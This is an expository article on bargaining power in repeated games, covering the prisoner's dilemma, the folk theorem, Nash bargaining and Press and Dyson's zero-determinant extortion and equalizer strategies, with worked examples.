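# Bargaining power in repeated games and between AI agents

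## Repeated games and the sources of bargaining power

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, and each can react to what the others did before. Two shops that watch each other's prices every week are playing one, as are a union and an employer who negotiate a new contract every few years. Such players usually have something to gain from one another but disagree about who should get most of it. Bargaining power is whatever lets one of them get the larger share. The players may be people, firms, governments or computer programs, including language models that researchers now set to negotiate and play these games. Much of the theory grew out of one small game in which two players each choose between two moves.

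### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, and they cannot make binding agreements. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same result; 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the customary numbers.

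According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), scholars usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and promises to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent.

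A player's best response is the choice that earns that player the most, given what the other does. When both players' choices are best responses to each other, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair of choices is called a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet once. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here both players would rather have the 3 each from mutual cooperation.

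### Playing the game again

In a repeated game, each player can respond to the other's last move, so a player who defects can be punished for it. Repetition also makes strategies much larger, because a strategy must specify a move for every history the player might face. Each round has four possible outcomes, so after ten rounds there are more than a million possible histories. Most research therefore focuses on strategies that can be described in a sentence. The most famous, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

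Whether repetition helps depends on how the game ends. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. Since both will defect in round 100 anyway, cooperating in round 99 gains them nothing, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Real people rarely follow it. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play 100 rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash, commenting on a draft of the report on the experiment, doubted that anyone could reason backwards through so many moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people in long games of known length behave much like people in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

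The backward argument starts from a known last round, so it does not work if the players never know that a round is the last. In the usual model, the game continues after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. At δ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average, and at δ = 0.99 a hundred. The same mathematics describes a game that never stops but whose players value a point in the next round at only δ points now. A player whose δ is close to 1 is called patient. For very long games, a convenient way to compare players is by their long-run payoff, the average they earn per round.

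A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If both players use it, each earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects instead earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting exactly when δ, the probability of another round, is at least one half. In that case neither player gains by defecting, so steady cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

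Defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium, because it is the best response to an opponent who defects in every round regardless of what happens. Repetition therefore adds an enormous number of equilibria without removing any of the bad ones.

### The folk theorem

Two facts limit the players' long-run payoffs. First, a player who defects in every round gets at least 1 per round whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who also defects in every round can hold that player to exactly 1. Neither player will settle for a long-run payoff below 1, since switching to constant defection would raise it. Second, a long-run payoff is an average of round payoffs, so the two players' long-run payoffs must be a weighted average of the pairs (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). Payoff pairs that meet this second condition are called feasible.

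Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) set out a version of the folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than the guaranteed level, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs if the players are patient enough. (The name comes from mathematical folklore, since game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.) In the proof, the players follow a pattern of moves that yields the chosen pair, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player to the guaranteed level from then on. Departing brings a gain in one round and a loss in every later round, and for a patient player the loss is larger.

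Equilibrium payoffs can be very unequal. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. Over many rounds Row averages 4 and Column averages 1.5. Both players respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting permanently. Column's best departure is to defect in a round of joint cooperation, which earns 5 instead of 3 in that round but then 1 per round instead of an average of 1.5. If δ is 0.85 or more, Column does better to keep to the pattern, so the pattern is an equilibrium. Its mirror image, in which Column averages 4, is also an equilibrium.

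Row could push its average up to about 4.33 while still leaving Column its guaranteed 1, by defecting on a cooperating Column in two rounds out of three. Patient players have equilibria with payoffs ranging from just above (1, 1) up to that limit.

The threats that sustain such patterns can be hollow, because in some games punishing a player forever also hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the theorem still holds in two-player games, because players can always arrange punishments of limited length that the punisher will want to carry out. The prisoner's dilemma does not require that result, because the punishment there is mutual defection, and a player who expects the other to defect loses nothing by defecting as well.

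The folk theorem permits nearly every outcome, so it doesn't predict whether Row gets 4, 3 or 1.5, and both players care a great deal about which it is. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over how to cooperate. By that definition, choosing among the equilibria of a repeated game is a bargaining problem.

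### Dividing a gain

The simplest bargaining problem is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or refuses the division. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers the smallest such amount.

Other divisions are Nash equilibria too. If the responder plans to refuse anything under 5, offering 5 is the proposer's best response. But the plan isn't credible, because a responder who is offered 4 would get nothing by refusing it. People still refuse low offers. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, an eye-tracking study from 2022, reports that most proposers offer 40 to 50% of the sum and that responders tend to reject offers below 30%. *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a modelling paper from 2026,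 reports that people in experiments across many societies consistently deviate from the smallest-offer prediction. A proposer who expects low offers to be refused has a selfish reason to offer more.

The proposer's advantage also shrinks if the responder can make a counter-offer. Suppose the two take turns proposing, and each refusal multiplies the value of the money by δ. A proposer then has to offer just what the responder could get by refusing and proposing next. If the proposer's share is x, the responder could get the same share one turn later, which is worth δx now. So x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.5 the first proposer gets two thirds of the money, and at δ = 0.99 barely more than half. When the players differ in patience, the more patient one has an advantage. A player with a δ of 0.95 facing one with a δ of 0.9 gets about 69% when proposing first and about 66% when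 the other player does.

What the players get if they never agree is their disagreement payoff, or fallback. In the ultimatum game it is 0 for both. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, made it the starting point of a general solution. Nash imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and listed conditions that a reasonable bargain between them should meet:

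- No other available bargain is better for both.
- If the possible bargains look the same from both sides, the two gain equally.
- If the parties would pick a certain bargain from a wide range, they still pick it from a narrower range that contains it.
- The units in which each person measures satisfaction make no difference.

The only rule that meets all of these is to choose the bargain that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is its payoff minus its fallback.

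In his proof, Nash first chooses units so that the bargain with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Nash then enlarges the set of available bargains to a square that contains them all, is symmetric between the two people, and has one edge along the line where the gains add up to 2. The first two conditions require the choice of (1, 1) from the square. Under the third, removing the added bargains doesn't change that choice.

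The rule is easy to apply when the parties are dividing money. Suppose two people divide 10, and both have a fallback of 0. If the first receives x, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), which is largest at x = 5, so each gets 5. If the first person's fallback is 4 instead, the product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), which is largest at x = 7, so they get 7 and 3. In effect, each party takes their fallback and they split the remaining 6 equally. Without money to even out the gains, one party can gain more than the other. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings, and the best swap by this rule leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5.

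A fallback that ends the talks affects the deal only if it is better than the deal the person could already get. Muthoo gives the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000 for it. If they are equally patient, they will settle on £60,000. A fixed offer of £59,000 from a rival buyer changes nothing, because Mohan knows Aruna will not give up £60,000 for less, but an offer of £65,000 would force him to match it. Likewise, a fixed outside offer of 4 would leave the division of 10 at 5 and 5. The split becomes 7 and 3 if the first person receives the 4 while the talks continue, as Aruna enjoys living in her house until she sells it, or if an outside event may break off the talks and leave that person with 4. Mutual defection in a repeated game resembles living in the house, because the players collect 1 each in every round until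 they agree.

Nash's rule picks (3, 3) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if both players' fallback is 1, as expected in a symmetric game. But the rule assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. In a repeated game, each player affects the other's payoff in every round and can do so on purpose. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where threats play a role, and the division of 10 shows why they should. Suppose both people have a fallback of 0, but the first can lower the second person's to −4. The product is now x(14 − x), and the split is again 7 and 3. Under Nash's rule, lowering the other side's fallback by 4 is worth as much as raising one's own by 4.

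### Four sources of bargaining power

Four sources of bargaining power recur in the study of repeated games and negotiation. A player with a better fallback loses less by turning down poor terms. A patient player can wait through a delay that hurts the other side. A player can also commit to a demand in advance, so that the other side must treat it as fixed, though two parties who commit to incompatible demands may end up with no deal. Finally, a player may be able to control the other's payoff by choosing a strategy that ties it to their own. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, now called zero-determinant strategies, that do this whatever the opponent chooses.

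## How one player can fix the relation between two payoffs

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, give an example in which one player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The proof needs only undergraduate algebra, but it surprised people who had worked on such strategies for years, as Akin recalls in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

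### Strategies that remember one round

Press and Dyson worked with memory-one strategies, whose user bases the probability of cooperating only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round, in this order: both cooperated, only the user cooperated, only the opponent cooperated, both defected. Tit for tat, for example, is (1, 0, 1, 0). The user also needs an opening move, but it rarely matters in a long game.

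Press and Dyson give the example (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Its user cooperates with probability 11/13 (about 85%) after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after a round in which only the user cooperated, 7/26 (about 27%) after a round in which only the opponent did, and 0 after mutual defection. The user's long-run payoff then exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by exactly three times as much as the opponent's does.

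### Why the relation holds

The shortest proof, which Akin credits to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, follows the user's chance of cooperating from round to round. If the user has just cooperated and will cooperate next time with probability 11/13, that chance has gone from 1 to 11/13, a change of −2/13. If the user has just defected and will cooperate next time with probability 7/26, it has gone from 0 to 7/26, a change of 7/26. So after each outcome, the chance changes by the listed probability minus 1 if the user cooperated, and by the listed probability itself if the user defected.

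Add up these changes over many rounds and the rises and falls cancel. What remains is the user's chance of cooperating at the end minus the chance at the start, and that difference can never be larger than 1. Spread over thousands of rounds it comes to almost nothing. Write a, b, c and d for the long-run fractions of rounds with each of the four outcomes, in the usual order, and p1 to p4 for the user's probabilities. Then

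a(p1 − 1) + b(p2 − 1) + c·p3 + d·p4 = 0.

The opponent's choices affect a, b, c and d, but no choice can break the equation. The user, meanwhile, controls everything that multiplies them. The trick is to make the four changes proportional to some combination of the payoffs. To gain three times as much as the opponent, the user takes the user's gain over 1, subtracts three times the opponent's gain over 1, and divides by 26:

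| Last round | User's gain | Opponent's gain | User's gain minus 3 × opponent's | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| Only the user cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes average zero in the long run, so the column they came from does too. The user's average gain is therefore three times the opponent's.

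This is easy to check by hand. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the user switches from cooperating to defecting as often as from defecting to cooperating in the long run. If the user cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds, then (2/13)x = (7/26)(1 − x), so x = 7/11. The opponent gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 21/11, about 1.91. The user averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, about 3.73. The opponent therefore gains 10/11 over 1, and the user gains 30/11, three times as much.

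Against an opponent who always defects, the user eventually defects and never cooperates again. Both then get 1, so both gains above 1 are zero and the user's is still three times the opponent's. Against an opponent who tosses a coin in every round, the payoffs fall in between, at about 1.52 for the opponent and 2.56 for the user.

### The determinant

Press and Dyson derived the result with a different method, which gave the strategies their name. Suppose the opponent also plays a memory-one strategy, with probabilities q1 to q4 listed from the opponent's own point of view. The two strategies together determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other. The long-run frequencies are the ones that these moves leave unchanged, and they can be found by solving a small set of linear equations.

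The standard solution uses determinants. A determinant is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, and it is zero whenever one column is a multiple of another. Take any four numbers f1 to f4, one for each outcome. Their long-run average is proportional to the determinant of this grid:

| Last round | Both cooperate next | User cooperates next | Opponent cooperates next | Number to average |
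|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| Only the user cooperated | p2q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | p3q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| Both defected | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

Press and Dyson got the second column by adding the chances of "both cooperate" and "only the user cooperates", which leaves the determinant unchanged. The sum is the chance that the user cooperates, so the column depends only on the user's probabilities. If the user makes it a multiple of the last column, the determinant is zero, and so is the average. The second column holds the same four changes as before, so putting −4, −13, 7 and 0 in the last column gives the same result as the earlier proof.

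Dividing the determinant by a second one, in which f1 to f4 are all 1, gives the average. If the second determinant is also zero, the formula gives no answer. This happens when two tit-for-tat players meet, because their long-run play depends on their opening moves. The argument from the user's chance of cooperating still works in such cases.

### Why a longer memory does not help the opponent

Press and Dyson proved that an opponent who remembers a thousand rounds gains nothing from the longer memory against a user who remembers one, as long as the user sticks to the strategy. Suppose the opponent defects after mutual cooperation exactly when the user has defected at least 30 times in the last 100 rounds, and that this condition holds in 40% of the rounds that follow mutual cooperation. The user's next move depends only on the last round, so after mutual cooperation it is independent of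 that condition. The outcomes therefore occur exactly as often as they would against an opponent who defects after mutual cooperation at random with probability 0.4.

One can average out any long-memory strategy in the same way. Press and Dyson write that, from the user's side, the longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator". They also proved that the opponent cannot escape the fixed relation between payoffs, even by changing strategy on every move.

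### Extortion

For an extortion factor χ, Press and Dyson's general formula, with the usual payoffs, is

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

φ can be anything above 0 and up to 1/(4χ + 1). It determines how strongly the user reacts to each outcome and has no effect on the ratio of the gains. The example above has χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. Raising φ to 1/13 changes the strategy to (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) but keeps the same 3 to 1 split.

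Once the ratio is fixed, both payoffs rise and fall together. An opponent who wants more can get it only by giving the user more as well, and both do best when the opponent always cooperates. The payoffs are then:

| Extortion factor χ | User | Opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
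| no limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

At χ = 3, the user gets 0.73 more than from steady mutual cooperation, and the opponent gets 1.09 less. The user's maximum payoff of 4.33 is the same ceiling as in the folk theorem. At that maximum, the opponent earns no more by cooperating than by always defecting, so the user has to accept less to give the opponent a reason to cooperate.

The case χ = 1 is tit for tat. Its four changes are 0, −1, 1 and 0, which are one fifth of the user's payoff minus the opponent's. The equation then gives b = c, so the players are exploited equally often and their payoffs are equal. Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only tit for tat might have thought any such link between the payoffs had to be fair.

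The line can also pass through the payoffs from mutual cooperation, 3 each, instead of those from mutual defection. A generous strategy does this and makes its user bear the larger share of any shortfall from 3. With (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), for example, the user falls short of 3 by twice as much as the opponent. If the opponent always cooperates, both get 3.

### Setting the opponent's payoff

Instead of fixing the ratio, the user can fix the opponent's payoff directly. To hold that payoff at 2, the user sets each change to (2 − the opponent's payoff for that outcome)/4. The opponent's payoffs are 3, 5, 0 and 1, so the changes are −1/4, −3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the strategy is (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

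If the opponent always cooperates, the user cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and the opponent averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the opponent always defects, the user cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and the opponent averages 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. The user's own payoff is 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. So the user has complete control over the opponent's payoff but very little over their own, and the opponent has no selfish reason to prefer either case.

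Press and Dyson suggest that the user can move the target up and down according to some property of the opponent's last 1,000 moves, so that an opponent who seeks higher payoffs learns whatever behaviour the user chooses to reward. The user has to move the target slowly, because the opponent's behaviour shows up only in averages over many rounds.

Akin points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described these strategies in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1997 and called them equalizers. Press and Dyson, who knew of no earlier work on zero-determinant strategies, arrived at them in 2012 as part of a larger family that includes extortion.

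Players cannot fix their own payoff this way. The change in the user's probability of cooperating is measured from 1 after cooperating, so it can never be positive, and from 0 after defecting, so it can never be negative. The user therefore needs one move that always gives a payoff at or above the target and another that always gives a payoff at or below it. The opponent gets 3 or 5 when the user cooperates and 0 or 1 when the user defects, so the user can fix the opponent's payoff at any target from 1 to 3. The user's own payoff is 1 or 5 after defecting and 0 or 3 after cooperating. If defecting is the move that gives the higher payoffs, the target must be both 1 or less and 3 or more, which is impossible. If cooperating is, the target must be both 0 or less and 5 or more, which is also impossible.

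### Which games allow it

The same test works in games with any finite number of players and actions. *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Ueda, 2022) proves that a player has a zero-determinant strategy exactly when, for some weighted combination of the payoffs, one of the player's actions keeps the combination at or above zero and another keeps it at or below zero, whatever the other players do.

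Rock-paper-scissors fails the test because every move can win, lose or draw, so no move always pushes the payoffs in one direction. (Choosing the three moves at random with equal chances holds both average payoffs at zero, but a player who does that isn't reacting to anything.) Ueda showed that either player can force equal payoffs in a symmetric two-player game that has no cycle of moves like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

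Players may also have a continuous range of options, such as how much to contribute to a joint project. According to *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025), McAvoy and Hauert showed earlier that two suitable actions, possibly randomized, are enough for a player to fix the relation between the payoffs, whatever the full set of actions. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives related conditions for games whose state changes between rounds.

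Dimou and McAvoy (2025) proved in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that a longer memory doesn't let a player enforce more relations in games with a finite number of actions. If a player can enforce a relation with any strategy, however complex, they can also enforce it by looking back one round and mixing between two fixed, possibly randomized, ways of playing. The player must also remember their own previous probabilities, not just the actual moves. The paper also tests a game with three actions, in which each player could defect, give up 1 to give the other player 3, or give up 2.5 to give the other player 4. Players could still enforce straight-line relations there, much as in the two-action game.

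Dimou and McAvoy also proved that the lowest payoff a user can impose on the opponent is the guaranteed level from the folk theorem.

### Short games, mistakes and hidden costs

So far the game has gone on indefinitely. If it instead continues after each round with probability δ, the user can still enforce a relation between the expected payoffs, provided δ is high enough. Dimou and McAvoy's formula implies that the minimum δ for an extortion factor χ in the usual game is 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1). This minimum is 0.96 for χ = 1.1, 0.78 for χ = 2 and 9/13 (about 0.69) for χ = 3. It falls to 0.5 for very large χ and for equalizers.

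Harsher terms need less patience because an extortionate user has to defect in the first round. A user who opened by cooperating would fall behind an opponent who always defects. After the user defects, a fully cooperative opponent is behind 5 points to 0, and only rounds of mutual cooperation can bring the ratio of the gains down to χ. The closer χ is to 1, the more of those rounds it takes. No finite number of them makes the payoffs exactly equal, and Dimou and McAvoy proved that in a symmetric game like this one a player can enforce equality only if the game never ends.

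At δ = 9/13 a game lasts 3.25 rounds on average. The user can still enforce χ = 3 by defecting in the first round and then playing (1, 0, 7/9, 0). Against an opponent who always cooperates, the user gets 41/11 per round and the opponent gets 21/11, both the same as in the endless game.

In a match with a fixed number of rounds, the relation holds only approximately. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proves that the total error stays within a constant bound, however long the match and whatever the opponent does. For the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), the user's expected total gain differs from three times the opponent's by at most 26 points, or 0.26 per round over 100 rounds. For the equalizer above, the opponent's expected total is always within 4 points of twice the number of rounds. These limits apply to expected payoffs, so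 a single match can fall outside them by chance.

*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) studies a repeated game in which each player sees only a signal of the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. Zero-determinant strategies still exist in that game. The only other strategies that enforce a straight-line relation between the two payoffs are those that cooperate with the same probability in every round.

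Errors do weaken extortion, though. The user of (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) never cooperates after mutual defection. But a user who mistakes the opponent's defection for cooperation will sometimes cooperate in the next round, so an opponent who always defects collects more than the payoff for mutual defection. With such errors, a user can't enforce an extortionate relation measured exactly from that payoff. To prevent the opponent's gain, the user would have to defect after every defection of their own, and then they couldn't enforce a relation of that kind at all.

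Hidden costs are a bigger obstacle to fixing the relation between payoffs. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who privately lean towards cooperating or defecting and who pay a cost whenever they act against that leaning. Neither player can see the other's leaning, so neither can observe or correct for its effect on the other's payoff. The paper proves that no zero-determinant strategy exists in this game. If the cost of cooperating reluctantly differs enough from the cost of defecting reluctantly, a player may still be able to enforce an inequality, such as keeping the opponent's long-run payoff below a ceiling.

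### What the power rests on

When an extortionate user with χ = 3 meets an opponent who always cooperates, the opponent cannot do better by changing strategy, but the user can. Always defecting would give the user 5 per round instead of 3.73 for as long as the opponent kept cooperating. The two strategies therefore do not form a Nash equilibrium, and the user has to commit to extortion despite the short-term gain from defecting. Commitment makes sense because an opponent who learns would soon stop cooperating with a constant defector.

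It also needs an opponent who changes. Press and Dyson ran simulations in which the user kept to χ = 5 while the opponent took small steps in whatever direction raised its own payoff. They show ten runs, which differ in how easily the opponent could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, and in a much larger number of other runs, the opponent ended up always cooperating, which gave the user 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens, and with other payoffs it can fail at the start. If mutual defection paid more than 2.5 and the other payoffs stayed the same, an opponent who began by always defecting would lose from its first small step towards cooperation, so it would keep defecting.

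Extortion earns little against opponents who don't learn. Shulman (2012) points out in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it leads to mutual defection against tit for tat. Shulman also describes a computer tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran with about 20 strategies. The extortionate strategy, with χ = 2, won more individual matches than any other except constant defection, but in total points it finished ahead of only constant defection.

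Press and Dyson saw a different danger in an opponent with a theory of mind, meaning one who understands that the user also makes choices and might change strategy. The game then becomes an ultimatum game. The user has proposed an unequal division, and the opponent can refuse it by defecting until the user offers something better.

At χ = 3, refusal lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.91 per round and the user's by 2.73, so the harsher the terms, the more a refusal hurts the user compared with the opponent. The opponent gets a quarter of the joint gain, a share that responders in ultimatum experiments would tend to refuse. A user who sees the opponent keep refusing may lower χ, perhaps to 1.

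Whether refusing makes sense depends on whether the user is still paying attention. Press and Dyson imagine a user who starts the strategy and then goes to lunch. Refusing then only costs the opponent money, because the user isn't there to be persuaded. They therefore think the user should leave the strategy running against an opponent that merely adapts, but stay and watch for signs of refusal against one with a theory of mind. The opponent, in turn, has to work out whether the user is still watching.

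## When both players fix payoff relations

A player can use a zero-determinant strategy without the opponent's cooperation, so both players can use one at once. Each then imposes a linear relation on the same two long-run payoffs. On a graph with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other, each relation is a line, and the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross.

### Where the lines cross

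Suppose Row extorts with factor 3 and Column extorts with factor 2. If Row's gain over 1 is x, Column's strategy makes Column's gain 2x, and Row's strategy then makes Row's gain 3 × 2x = 6x. So x = 6x, which means x is 0 and both players get 1, the payoff for mutual defection. They keep getting 1 as long as neither changes strategy, but extortioners who keep learning can still reach cooperation.

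Tit for tat also leads to mutual defection. It makes the two players' payoffs equal, and if one player's gain is three times the other's, the payoffs can be equal only when both gains are zero. If both players start by cooperating, they first both defect in about the tenth round on average, and neither cooperates again.

Column does better with a generous strategy such as (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which makes Column's shortfall from 3 twice as large as Row's. If Column gets 1 + y, Row gets 1 + 3y, so their shortfalls are 2 − y and 2 − 3y. Solving 2 − y = 2(2 − 3y) gives y = 0.4, so Row gets 2.2 and Column gets 1.4. If Row plays (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), both players defect in about 54% of rounds and both cooperate in about 21%.

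When both players use equalizer strategies, each directly sets the other's payoff and has no influence over their own. If Row holds Column's payoff at 2 and Column holds Row's at 3, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2.

In the next table, Row always extorts with factor 3 and only Column's strategy changes.

| Column's strategy | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, factor 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
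| Equalizer, Row's payoff set to 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Generous, factor 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| Equalizer, Row's payoff set to 3 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

All six points lie on Row's line, and Column's strategy decides how far up it the pair gets.

Almost every zero-determinant line passes through just one point where the two players' payoffs are equal. That payoff is 1 for an extortionate strategy, 3 for a generous one, and the chosen target for an equalizer. (Tit for tat is the exception, because its line consists entirely of equal payoffs.) Akin found that when two such lines meet, the player whose line has the lower equal-payoff point always earns more.

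Having the lower number is still a poor way to earn points. If both lines slope upward, as extortionate and generous ones do, two players with the same number both earn that number. If one of them switches to a line with a lower number, that player gets ahead of the other but earns less than before. For instance, two generous players get 3 each, but if one switches to extortion with factor 3, that player gets 2.2 and the other gets 1.4. A player who instead switches to a line with a higher number falls behind but earns more. If one of two extortioners turns generous, that player's payoff rises from 1 to 1.4.

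### Why the relations never contradict each other

Ueda and Tanaka (2018), in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, proved that players cannot enforce payoff relations that contradict each other. Two distinct parallel lines would be a contradiction of this kind, since no pair of payoffs satisfies both. Similarly, in a three-player game, one player cannot fix the third player's payoff at 2 while another fixes it at 3.

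In the example, one player would have to make the third player's payoff minus 2 average zero, and the other would have to make the same payoff minus 3 average zero. These two quantities differ by 1 in every round, so their averages also differ by 1 and cannot both be zero. Therefore no game can offer both strategies. The general proof uses the same idea. If a set of relations had no common solution, some weighted sum of them would cancel out all the payoffs and leave a nonzero constant. But each relation averages zero, so the sum must too, which is a contradiction.

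The theorem covers any finite number of players and moves. It assumes that the game never ends, that later rounds count as much as earlier ones, and that players look back only one round. They don't need to see each other's moves, as long as everyone sees the same public signal. For example, the theorem would cover a sealed-bid auction in which bidders learn only who won.

The theorem implies that if several players agree to impose a set of relations together, none of them can secretly wreck the plan by imposing a relation that contradicts the others. It also limits a single player with three or more moves, who can sometimes impose two relations at once and so fix both payoffs in a two-player game. If the game is symmetric, those payoffs must be equal, because if Row could fix 4 for Row and 2 for Column, then Column could fix 4 for Column and 2 for Row, and their relations would contradict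 each other.

Two players can, however, impose the same line, and then their payoffs also depend on their opening moves. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each if both open by cooperating, 1 each if both open by defecting, and 2.5 each if only one opens by defecting, because they take turns exploiting each other. Ueda and Tanaka proved that players cannot impose the same line if, after every outcome, every player has some chance of switching to each of their other moves.

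Akin's analysis has one further exception, in which both players force their payoffs to add up to 5. The strategy (2/3, 1, 0, 1) does this. If both players use it, eventually one defects while the other cooperates, and they repeat those moves in every later round. The defector then gets 5 per round and the cooperator gets 0. Both relations hold, but the opening moves or luck determine who gets the 5.

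### Press's treaty

If each player can set the other's payoff, they might agree to set both payoffs to the value for mutual cooperation, here 3. Press described such an agreement as an "enforceable treaty" in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an exchange with the writer William Poundstone on the website Edge. Under the treaty, a player whose own payoff drops can conclude that the other has broken the agreement, and may then lower the other's payoff by the same amount for the same length of time before raising it to 3 again.

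Press preferred this arrangement to a pair of tit-for-tat players, who are guaranteed equal payoffs but not high ones. Tit-for-tat players also respond to every move immediately, while players who control each other's average payoffs have time to stop and negotiate. A player who secretly breaks the treaty gains nothing, because the other player still sets the cheater's payoff.

With the usual payoffs, the equalizer that sets the opponent's payoff to 3 is (1, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3). If both players use it and cooperate in the first round, they cooperate in every round. If one of them defects by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation after about three and a half rounds on average, while two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other until one of them made another mistake.

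Suppose one player breaks the treaty and defects in every round. The victim, still playing the equalizer, cooperates with probability 2/3 after cooperating and 1/3 after defecting, so in the long run it cooperates in half of all rounds. The cheat averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and the victim averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Press was right that cheating doesn't raise the cheat's long-run payoff. The cheat does gain a little early on, scoring 5 in the first round, about 3.67 in the second and about 3.22 in the third, but the extra points never total more than 3. However, cheating doesn't lower the cheat's long-run payoff either, while the victim loses 2.5 points per round.

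The equalizer therefore does not deter cheating by itself. The deterrent is the victim's threat to replace it with a strategy that lowers the cheater's payoff.

### When the threat is credible

If a player keeps defecting, the victim gains by carrying out the threat to always defect, which raises the victim's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and cuts the defector's from 3 to 1.

It is less clear that the victim will finish the punishment once the cheat has returned to the treaty. The cheat's equalizer again gives the victim 3 whatever the victim does, so the victim does equally well by finishing the punishment or forgiving the cheat. To be deterred, the cheat has to believe that the victim will punish on principle or to protect a reputation for punishing.

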